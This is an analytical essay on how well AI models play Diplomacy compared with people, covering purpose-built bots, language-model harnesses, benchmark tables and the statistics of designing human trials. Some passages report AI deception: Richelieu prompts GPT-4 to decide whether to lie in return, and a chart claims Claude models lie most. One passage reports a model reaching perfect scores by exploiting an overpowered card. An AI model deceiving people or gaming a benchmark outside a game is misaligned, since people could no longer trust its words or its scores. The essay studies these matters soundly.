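Suppose it is a Fall turn. France owns Belgium and has an army there, another army in Burgundy and a fleet in Brest. England has fleets in the North Sea and the English Channel, and Germany has an army in Munich.

France correctly predicts that the North Sea fleet will attack Belgium with support from the Channel, and it expects the German army to hold. In that case, one supporting unit would be enough to keep Belgium, because England's attack and France's defence would both have a strength of 2. France therefore orders Burgundy to support Belgium and sends the fleet from Brest into the Mid-Atlantic to prepare for later expansion.

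Instead, Germany attacks Burgundy. The attack fails at 1 against 1, but it cuts Burgundy's support for Belgium. England now has 2 against 1 and takes Belgium. Because this is a Fall turn, France also loses the centre.

If France had foreseen the German attack, it could have ordered the Brest fleet to attack the Channel. That would have cut England's support as well, and Belgium would have held at 1 against 1. France might have predicted 19 of 20 opposing orders (95%) and still lost the centre because the one it missed was the German attack.

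Ni and colleagues found that such errors can make a model overconfident. They had DipNet choose one power's orders for ten turns, including retreats and builds, while a language model imagined how the board would change. A plan succeeded if the power finished with at least as many centres as it started with. When GPT-6-Sol had to guess the other players' orders, 83.6% of the plans succeeded in its imagined games, but only 39.8% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same orders in real games against six copies of DipNet.

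With everyone's orders supplied, the imagined success rate fell to 41.0%, close to the 41.4% those plans achieved when replayed. The overconfidence therefore came mainly from wrong guesses about opponents. The replay was a harsh test because the power couldn't change its plan when the real board turned out differently. DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it could see the real board each turn.

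### From separate skills to an average score

Among these tests, only the race across a passive map and the mix of negotiation tactics have human results to compare with the models'. The race has only one human entry, and the tactics comparison measures how closely models resemble people, not how skilled they are. The games with Cicero provide a stronger comparison, in which people persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, but Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy. The gap between models and people in prediction could be measured, but Ni and colleagues' study reports only the models' results.

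Even with a reliable human figure for every skill, the gaps between human and model performance couldn't simply be added, because some are measured in years and others in distances between styles or percentages of correct predictions. The value of a skill also depends on the position. In the drawn game scored earlier, which ended with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, the power with six would drop from 13.3% to 9.1% under sum-of-squares scoring if it lost one centre to the power with eight. If the same mistake made a player lose its 18th centre, it would lose the solo and perhaps a third of the points.

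The skills also affect one another. Better predictions are of little use to a model that can't turn them into legal orders. o1 finished with fewer centres when it could negotiate than when it couldn't, even though other models accepted most of its proposals in the separate test. To estimate how much a gap in one skill affects a model's score, researchers would need to change that skill alone and measure the effect in full games against people.

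## Estimating the gap through bots that have already played people

Cicero and Diplodocus each scored about twice as much as the people they faced. A newer model can play these bots without anyone having to recruit human players, which suggests an indirect way to estimate how it would do against people:

1. A bot outscored people.
2. A new model outscores the bot.
3. The new model would therefore outscore people.

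There are reasons to doubt both assumptions this method depends on: that the bot plays as well against the model as it did against people, and that the skills that beat the bot also beat people.

### DipLLM

The June 2025 paper *DipLLM* reports that a small language model, fine-tuned to choose moves in no-press games, outscored Cicero. The model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

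DipLLM chooses one unit's order at a time. Each prompt contains the board, the previous turn's orders, the orders DipLLM has already chosen this turn and a list of candidates for the next unit. The probability of a full set of orders is then

- P(order 1) × P(order 2, given order 1) × P(order 3, given orders 1 and 2) × …

For a power with ten units and 26 possible orders for each, the model makes ten choices among 26 options instead of one choice among 140 trillion. In the paper's example, DipLLM plays Turkey and has already ordered two units to support an attack on Greece by its fleet in the Ionian Sea. The prompt for the fleet's order includes both support orders, so the model can take into account that the attack would have a strength of 3. The list of candidate orders printed in the paper omits some legal moves, such as those to Albania and Apulia. If the software also narrowed the options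 during games, it made some of the choices for the model.

The training data came from games played by DipNet, an agent that Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). A search program rated sets of orders by balancing their expected score against how likely DipNet was to choose them, much as Diplodocus does. The developers then fine-tuned Llama to favour orders from highly rated sets. They estimate that this took 1.5% of the data Cicero needed, though they had to infer Cicero's total from its computing hardware.

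They also tested the two parts of the method separately, with one Llama agent against six copies of DipNet. These are the sum-of-squares scores:

| How Llama chose its orders | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning barely helped until the developers split the decision into parts. Even without fine-tuning, this split raised the model's score from 0.2% to 9.9%, another case where the harness had a large effect.

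For the comparison with Cicero, each of five agents played without search against six copies of each of the others. DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, while none of the other three exceeded 7%. The difference between the top two is small but much larger than the margins of error.

However, this version of Cicero lacked the search and negotiation used by the version that played people. Search can make a large difference, as it did when the two champions played SearchBot. A win over Cicero's network alone is therefore weak evidence about performance against the Cicero that beat people.

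The developers also had DipLLM play six copies of Cicero with search turned on. They report that DipLLM won more than 14.3% of these games, an equal share among seven players, even as they increased the amount of search. This result is better than the first, although Cicero still couldn't negotiate.

An appendix gives exact scores for a related test, in which DipLLM itself used different amounts of search. It averaged 16.7% without search and 20.2% with the most search. The table's caption lists the opponent as Cicero, but the text lists it as DipNet. Cicero is more likely, since DipLLM had scored 29.4% against DipNet without search. If the opponent was Cicero, DipLLM's 16.7% was only 2.8 points above the average of the six Ciceros. The appendix doesn't specify whether the Ciceros used search.

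General-purpose models did much worse than DipLLM. In a group of four, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. This suggests that general-purpose models of early 2025 were well behind Cicero's network at choosing moves, but newer models may have caught up.

### Richelieu

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that played against Cicero with negotiation. The system used an elaborate harness around GPT-4 without changing the model itself. Each turn, GPT-4 is prompted to identify allies and enemies, set a short-term goal, and compare that goal with similar situations stored in a memory. Before replying to a message, it is prompted to judge whether the sender is lying and whether to lie in return. The memory comes from games in which the system played all seven powers, so it used no records of human games.

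Richelieu and Cicero divided the seven powers between them. When Richelieu played four powers (57% of the seats), it won or led a draw in about 61% of games. When it played three (43%), it did so in about 46%. The researchers usually played 1,000 games with each line-up. If they did so here, luck alone would rarely produce such an advantage.

Richelieu's advantage over Cicero is still small. Guan and colleagues describe its score as about 10% higher under C-Diplo, a tournament scoring system that divides 99 points among the players in each game. With four Richelieus and three Ciceros, that is about 14.7 points for each Richelieu and 13.4 for each Cicero.

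Cicero may also have been at a disadvantage because it predicts what other players will do from records of human play, and those predictions could be less accurate against GPT-4. The same applies to DipLLM's games against Cicero with search. A bot designed to play with people may be easier for another program to beat than its record against people suggests.

The study also tested GPT-4 without Richelieu's extra modules. GPT-4 played three powers against four played by Cicero, and each of its powers won 0.4% of the time on average. In 94.6% of cases, its power was eliminated or another power won outright. Adding the modules one by one raised the win rate to 6.7%, and the biggest improvement came from setting short-term goals.

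GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there appears to be no published match between an unmodified 2026 frontier model and either Cicero or Diplodocus, so even the second step of the argument is missing for current models.

### Conventions that people don't share

The clearest evidence against the indirect argument comes from DORA, which learned entirely from self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA was clearly an excellent tactician, averaging 87% (78% after an adjustment for luck) in 26 games against five leading players of that version, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy.

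They then trained DORA for the seven-player no-press game and ran games with one agent against six copies of another. HumanDNVI-NPU in the table also learned from self-play, but started from networks trained on human games.

| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
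| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, and a single DORA scored below its equal share among six SearchBots, so which bot does better depends on which is in the majority.

This is probably because the two follow different conventions for cooperating. Suppose France and England each have a unit next to Belgium, which Germany holds. They can take it if one attacks and the other supports. In one group of agents, France might always attack and England always support, while another group does the reverse, and either convention works within its group. But if a France from the first group plays with an England from the second, both attack, each with strength 1, and Germany keeps Belgium. In the opposite pairing, both offer support and neither attacks.

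A game of Diplomacy has seven players, who form 21 pairs. If six players share a set of conventions, the 15 pairs among them can coordinate, and the other six pairs all include the outsider. The outsider therefore has trouble coordinating with every possible ally, while each of the other players has trouble with only one.

A DORA bot can score poorly even among copies of another DORA. When Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the training from a different random starting point, the original DORA averaged 7.5% among six copies of the new one, and the new one averaged 3.2% among six copies of the original. Both were trained with the same method, so their different conventions probably matter more here than any difference in skill.

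### Beating a bot and losing to people

Results between players can also form a loop. Suppose that a new model (A), an older bot (B) and a typical human player (C) have these ratings for each phase of a two-player game:

| | Opening | Middle game | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B: older bot | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C: human player | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that one phase decides each game, that the opening, middle game and endgame are equally likely to be that phase, and that the player with the higher rating in it wins. The model beats the bot in two games out of three because it is better in the opening and the endgame. The bot beats the human in two out of three because it is better in the opening and the middle game. But the human beats the model in two out of three, being better in the middle game and the endgame. Anyone who knew only the first two results would expect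 the model to beat the human easily.

Something similar happened with real agents. In the pool of bots that Bakhtin and colleagues used to test Diplodocus in 2022, DORA averaged 13% and SearchBot 7%. SearchBot had averaged 26.6% against people on webDiplomacy, so by the indirect argument DORA should have done at least as well. In the 2022 tournament, DORA averaged only 13% against people and ranked 32nd of the 43 regular participants. The human opponents were different, and the 2022 study used a retrained DORA, but those differences are unlikely to explain a score about half as high as expected.

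A program can also win by learning one opponent's weaknesses. In the two-player game, the 2021 team trained an agent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. DORA had beaten top human players, but nobody tested whether the new agent could. A program that beats six copies of one bot may likewise be exploiting that bot's weaknesses.

### Keeping agents close to human play

Later agents did better with people because their developers limited how far self-play could take them from human habits. For HumanDNVI-NPU, they kept using a network trained on human games to suggest candidate moves, and they stopped training early. Both measures helped. The agent averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. At 100,000 updates, it averaged 34.3%, compared with 20.5% for a version that could change its suggestions during training.

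BRBot was trained against six imitations of human players. Such imitations make some blunders that people rarely make, and an agent can learn to rely on them. Diplodocus partly avoids this problem because its model of its opponents is more varied.

The 2022 team measured drift from human play by checking how often each agent's top-ranked move matched the one a person had chosen in about 630 human games. DORA's moves matched people's less often as training went on. Diplodocus-High continued to predict people's moves well while its score rose. Each of the three experts who reviewed the tournament games picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

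Diplodocus's naval opening as Germany showed that a bot can play well with people without playing exactly like them. Markus Zijlstra, the expert who described that opening in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, now uses a milder version and tries to ally with France from the start. If other players have also learned from the bots, Cicero and Diplodocus might not score as well today as they did in 2022, which would weaken the first step of the argument too.

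### What a win over a bot can establish

Five agents have average scores both in the 2022 pool of bots and against people:

| Agent | Among bots | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |
| SearchBot | 7% | 26.6% |

The first four agents all played in the same human tournament, and they rank in nearly the same order there as in the pool. Only the two versions of Diplodocus swap places, and their scores are too close to separate. SearchBot is a large exception. Results against a varied pool of opponents therefore seem to be a useful but unreliable guide to results against people, and four or five agents are too few to show how often that guide is wrong.

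A model that regularly outscores strong bots in no-press games must be tactically competent, since it has to read the map, coordinate its units and take advantage of mistakes. Those skills also matter against people. DipLLM's results are good evidence of this competence. A heavy defeat by bots is harder to interpret, since SearchBot scored about 1% against six DORAs and still did very well against people. GPT-4's losses to Cicero are more informative, because Cicero's play is known to work against people.

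None of these results can be converted into an average score against people who negotiate. DipLLM can't send messages, which would put it at a disadvantage in a full-press game. Richelieu did negotiate, but only with other programs. In the controlled games between people and Cicero, the bot was harder to persuade than the human players. A model that negotiates well might therefore gain much more against people than it does against Cicero, while one that annoys its allies might lose points against people that it wouldn't lose against Cicero.

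## The measured gap for general-purpose models and its trend

There is no known published series of full Diplomacy games between general-purpose models and human players, so it is unknown which side would score higher on average, or by how much. Researchers have measured a gap for purpose-built agents, but the most recent scores from games with one agent and six people date from 2022. General-purpose models have full-game scores only against programs.

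### Tests that come close

In late September 2026, @sensho posted a chart comparing language models at Diplomacy. Its author ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead of the others in skill and claims that Anthropic's Claude models lie the most. No public write-up seems to give the opponents, the number of games, the scoring system or a score for human players. Without a human score, the chart can't show a gap between Astra and people.

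Astra's lead is plausible because the model is much newer than any in the table that Duffy and colleagues published. But the size of the lead is hard to interpret without the missing details, since weak opponents or a small number of games could exaggerate it.

The claim about lying depends on how the chart's author identified lies. Software like Duffy and colleagues' can mistake a badly written order for a broken promise, and asking players to mark their own lies, as in the games with Cicero, relies on their honesty. The claim contrasts with Every's 2025 games, where Claude models often chose peace over victory. Both accounts could be right, because the models and prompts may have differed, and a player can lie often without attacking anyone.

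None of the other projects had people and models play a full game together. Li and colleagues compared how people and models negotiate but did not study win rates, which they listed as a limitation. AI Diplomacy, which Every started to find out whether models would stay truthful while competing, had models play all seven powers. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the only human player played France on a map where no other power fought back.

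### The scores so far

The table lists the main full-game results by the year they appeared. An empty cell means nobody measured the figure or it isn't public. The human average is the average score of the people in the same games. Where the developers didn't report it, it is calculated from the agent's score.

| Year | System | Type | Press | Opponents | Games | Average score | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
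| 2020 | SearchBot | Purpose-built | None | Six people | 116 | 26.6% | 12.2% |
| 2022 | DORA | Purpose-built | None | Six people | 50 | 13% | 14.5% |
| 2022 | BRBot | Purpose-built | None | Six people | 50 | 23% | 12.8% |
| 2022 | Diplodocus-Low | Purpose-built | None | Six people | 50 | 26% | 12.3% |
| 2022 | Diplodocus-High | Purpose-built | None | Six people | 50 | 27% | 12.2% |
| 2022 | Cicero | Purpose-built | Full | Six people | 40 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
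| 2024 | Cicero | Purpose-built | Full | Two to four people, and copies of itself | 24 | 6.0 centres | 3.3 centres |
| 2024 | Richelieu | GPT-4 with added modules | Full | Cicero | | About 14.7 of 99 points | |
| 2025 | DipLLM | Purpose-built | None | Copies of other bots | | 23.0% | |
| 2025 | o3-mini | General-purpose | None | DipLLM and two language models | | 16.3% | |
| 2025 | 18 models in AI Diplomacy | General-purpose | Full | One another | 15 | | |
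| 2026 | o3, playing France | General-purpose | Full | Six copies of Devstral-Small | 20 | 41.2 (Game Score) | |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others in the September chart | General-purpose | | | | | |

Every row with a human average is for a purpose-built agent. The scores in the other rows come from several scoring systems and from games against very different opponents, so they can't be ranked against one another.

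### Purpose-built agents since 2020

The best purpose-built agents scored almost the same against people in 2022 as in 2020. Diplodocus-High scored 0.4 points higher than SearchBot, with a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, so the true change could be a large improvement or a large decline. The two agents also faced different people under different time limits, and most of SearchBot's games used draw-size scoring.

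The 2022 no-press tournament is better evidence of progress because four agents played under the same rules against one pool of participants. DORA, using the 2021 self-play method, averaged 13%, and Diplodocus-High averaged 27%. If DORA's results varied as much as Diplodocus's, luck would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. Keeping self-play close to human habits seems to have raised scores against people.

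No trend can be measured for full-press games because Cicero is the only agent with an average score against six human players. The 2024 games tested Cicero again, but in a different format, and measured supply centres. DipLLM is newer but has no results against human players.

Human players may also have improved since then. Markus Zijlstra, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, suspects that experienced players could raise their averages by using Diplodocus's opening as Germany, although he doesn't play the full version himself. If many regular players have learned from the bots in this way, a new agent that averaged 27% against them would be stronger than an earlier agent with the same average.

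Researchers could allow for this by entering an old agent and a new model in the same league. Cicero could serve as the old agent, since Meta AI released its code and invited requests for access to the model. Each agent would play separate games against six people from the same group. The difference between their average scores would show whether the new model does better than Cicero against today's players, and researchers wouldn't need to know how much those players have improved since 2022.

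### Language models since 2023

Language models have probably become much better at Diplomacy, but no single test has measured them over time. Without extra modules, GPT-4, from 2023, won with only 0.4% of the powers it played against Cicero. By early 2025, o1-preview could conquer a passive map in seven game years, while most of the other models in that test never finished. Later in 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all of Every's games between them. Because each result comes from a different test, some of the apparent improvement may be due to easier tests.

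Duffy and colleagues' fixed-opponent benchmark could provide a proper trend, but the models in their published table cover too short a period, from December 2024 to July 2025. The oldest, Llama 3.3 70B, outscored six of the newer ones, so over those months differences in size and training mattered more than release date.

Newer models would be straightforward to add to the table because the opponent, Devstral-Small, is open-weight and anyone can keep using the same version. The benchmark also leaves room for scores above o3's 41.2, since a model that won every game in 1915 would average at least 53.

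Twenty games per model would be too few to distinguish models with similar scores. If o3's ± figure is a 95% confidence interval, the standard deviation of its score across games was about 7 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two models would take about 190 games each. Based on the costs Duffy and colleagues report, those games would cost no more than about $2,400 per model, far less than the same number of games with paid human opponents.

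Such a trend would still measure performance against Devstral-Small, so rising benchmark scores would not show whether the gap with human players was shrinking, growing or unchanged.

### How many games a direct trial needs

Diplomacy scores vary widely from game to game, so an average over a few games is mostly luck. SearchBot, for example, won 16 of its 116 games and lost 57, so nearly two-thirds of them ended with either the full score or zero.

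The published margins of error can be used to calculate how large this variation is:

- standard deviation per game = standard error × √(number of games)

For Diplodocus, this gives 4 × √50, or about 28 points. The published standard error of 4 is rounded, so the real figure could be from about 25 to 32. For SearchBot, it gives 3.2 × √116, or about 34.5 points. SearchBot's games continued until someone won or the survivors agreed to a draw, which probably produced more extreme scores than games that stop at a set time.

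The 95% margin of error for a new trial is then

- margin = 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of games)

A related formula gives the number of games needed to detect a given edge, meaning the difference between the model's true average and a fixed baseline. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the edge is real. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires

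- games = (2.8 × standard deviation / edge)²

For an edge of 5 points and a standard deviation of 28, that is (2.8 × 28 / 5)², or about 246 games.

| Standard deviation per game | Margin after 20 games | Margin after 40 games | Games to detect a 5-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (low estimate for Diplodocus) | ±11 | ±8 | 196 |
| 28 (best estimate for Diplodocus) | ±12 | ±9 | 246 |
| 34.5 (SearchBot) | ±15 | ±11 | 373 |

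The natural baseline is an equal share among the seven players, or 14.3%. This share is known exactly, so it adds no error to the comparison. A model that scores 5 points above the baseline scores 5.8 points above its opponents' average.

A model exactly as good as the people it faces could easily average anywhere from 2% to 27% over 20 games, given a standard deviation of 28 percentage points per game. It would appear to match Cicero at the top of that range and look very weak at the bottom. Over 40 games, the range narrows to about 6% to 23%.

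A larger edge takes far fewer games to detect. Cicero averaged 11.5 points above the equal share, and an edge of that size takes about 47 games to detect. A series of 40 games is therefore reasonable for detecting a model as strong as Cicero, but much too short for detecting one that is slightly better or worse than the average player.

Comparing a model with an expert is harder because the expert's average also has to be measured. If each played separate games against the same kind of opponents, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 490 games from each, and few people would play that many. Researchers could combine the results of several experts, but the baseline would then be the average of players who differ in skill.

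Human opponents are the main expense. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid at least $70 per person per game. At that rate, 40 games with six people each would cost $16,800, and 246 games about $103,000, not counting the cost of running the model. Volunteers on webDiplomacy play for free, but they may not be willing to play an announced AI hundreds of times.

Time is another constraint. Cicero's 40 games took eight weeks, and at that pace 246 games would take about eleven months. AI companies release new models so often that the one being tested could be outdated before the trial ended. Running several games at once would solve this if enough players were available.

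The calculations assume that the games are independent, which isn't quite true. In Cicero's league, 82 people filled 240 seats. If a few strong players appear in many of the games, or if people adapt to how the model plays, the real margin of error will be larger than the calculated one.

The choice of powers also matters. A trial of 42 games, unlike one of 40, can have a model play each of the seven powers equally often, at six games each. This removes one source of unfairness but would barely shrink the margin of error. If a model's true averages for the seven powers had a standard deviation of 8 points, differences between powers would explain only about 8% of the total variation in its scores.

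### A forecast for a series of 40 games

*Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players* is a prediction market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet gives an estimate of the event's probability. People are betting on whether a model not trained specifically for Diplomacy will beat the average score of human players over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. The terms are based on Cicero's trial, in which Cicero scored double the average, but a later edit clarified that the model only has to score above average.

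On Manifold, the probability of "yes" fell from 61% in July 2025 to 56% in April 2026. Only about a dozen people appear to have taken part, so one or two of them could have caused the drop. The April figure also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The question is about a single series, so luck could decide the result. The table shows the approximate chances for models of different strengths, based on a standard deviation of 28 points per game. A model's true average is what it would score over very many games against the same people.

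| Model's true average | Chance of outscoring its opponents in 40 games | Chance of doubling their average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | Less than 1% |
| 14.3% | 50% | 1% |
| 17% | 73% | 4% |
| 20% | 90% | 13% |
| 25.8% | More than 99% | 57% |

A model clearly weaker than its opponents, with a true average of 10%, would still pass about one time in six. If five such models each played a separate 40-game series, the chance that at least one passed would be about 60%. A single pass among many attempts would therefore be much weaker evidence than a pass in a series announced in advance.

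The last row suggests how much luck could have affected Cicero's best-known result. An agent whose true average was exactly 25.8% would double its opponents' average in only 57% of such series. In the rest, it would almost always finish ahead of them, but with less than twice their average.

The 56% price also depends on whether traders expect someone to organise the 40 games, which nobody seems to have done so far. The price alone therefore can't show how likely they think the model is to pass. It would imply a 56% chance of passing if they thought a suitable trial was certain, but 80% if they thought a trial was only 70% likely.

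Several terms of the question are open to interpretation:

- The question doesn't specify full-press or no-press games. A no-press series would be easier to run, but it wouldn't test negotiation.
- It doesn't set limits on the harness. Software that lists legal moves leaves the decisions to the model, while a search program like Cicero's would make many of them for it.
- It excludes models trained specifically for Diplomacy, but not clearly those that practised the game among many other tasks.
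- It doesn't require the organisers to hide the AI's presence, as they did for Cicero, so people could unite against it.

Manifold decides the result itself, so its interpretation of these terms could matter as much as the model's score. The scoring system is less of a problem because the passing threshold is an average above 14.3% under either draw-size or sum-of-squares scoring, whether "human players" means the model's own opponents or the people on the site who play only against each other. But the two systems could still give different results for the same games, as they did for SearchBot.

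### Other games with human scores

General-purpose models have been scored against people in some other games. Those results can't be converted into Diplomacy scores, but they show that models can outscore people in one game and trail them in another, and that the gap can change within months.

*Earthborne Rangers* is a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on a single-player version with no rivals or negotiation. A model plays the first five days of the game's story ten times and can keep notes. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two attempts.

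Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in July 2026, the best models scored far below an experienced player's 20 and didn't improve over 30 attempts. Much of the problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. The experienced player lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and could play for about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight.

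Even then, whether the models scored above or below humans depended on which humans they were compared with. Epoch AI guessed that most beginners would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first attempt, and expected the models to do better on their own first attempts than many inexperienced people. It had no measured scores for beginners at that point, and its expert baseline came from one player's recollections.

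Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying experience, two of whom dropped out, and paid them $30 an hour to play under nearly the same conditions as the models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average performed above the human median and have occasionally matched the best human. Within about three months, published results went from showing models far below an expert to showing them above a typical participant.

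According to a summary on *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page for one of the benchmark's developers, Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it. The human participants played before the ban, and the best of them also used the card, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the models.

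The human median is also uncertain, because it comes from only 13 people. Epoch AI found them through the benchmark creators' personal and professional contacts. Even if they had been a random sample of some larger group, that group's median could plausibly be anywhere between the third-lowest and third-highest of their scores.

The models can now also learn from practice, which July's models could not do. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two. In an independent audit, Generality Labs praised the game's construction but warned that the note-taking system might hold models back, so the scores may understate their ability.

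Models do much worse in *So Long Sucker*, a four-player game in which players need allies to survive but must eventually betray them to win. This makes it closer to Diplomacy than *Earthborne Rangers* is. In *SLS-Bench v1*, an exploratory online benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest win rate of any model against people, winning 9.8% of 51 games that involved human players. Llama 3.3 70B won 2.8% of 108 such games.

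An equal share in a four-player game is 25%, so both models did clearly worse than an average player would. With so few games, Gemini's true rate could be from about 4% to 21%, and Llama's from 1% to 8%, but neither range reaches 25%. Llama was also the first player eliminated in 37.5% of its games, compared with 25% if all four players were equally likely to be eliminated first.

There are some reasons to doubt these figures. The benchmark lists 698 evaluated games, but its counts of 146 games between AIs and 605 with people add up to 751. People played in a web browser, and there is little information about how experienced they were. The rules also varied, with games using three, five or seven chips per player.

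Models beat people in *Earthborne Rangers*, which tests solitary planning, and lost to them in *So Long Sucker*, which involves betrayal. The *So Long Sucker* results are for models from 2024 and 2025, while the strongest *Earthborne Rangers* results are for models released in late 2026, so the difference could come from the type of game or from the age of the models. Separating the two explanations would require testing GPT-6 Astra or a model of similar strength against people in a game of alliances.
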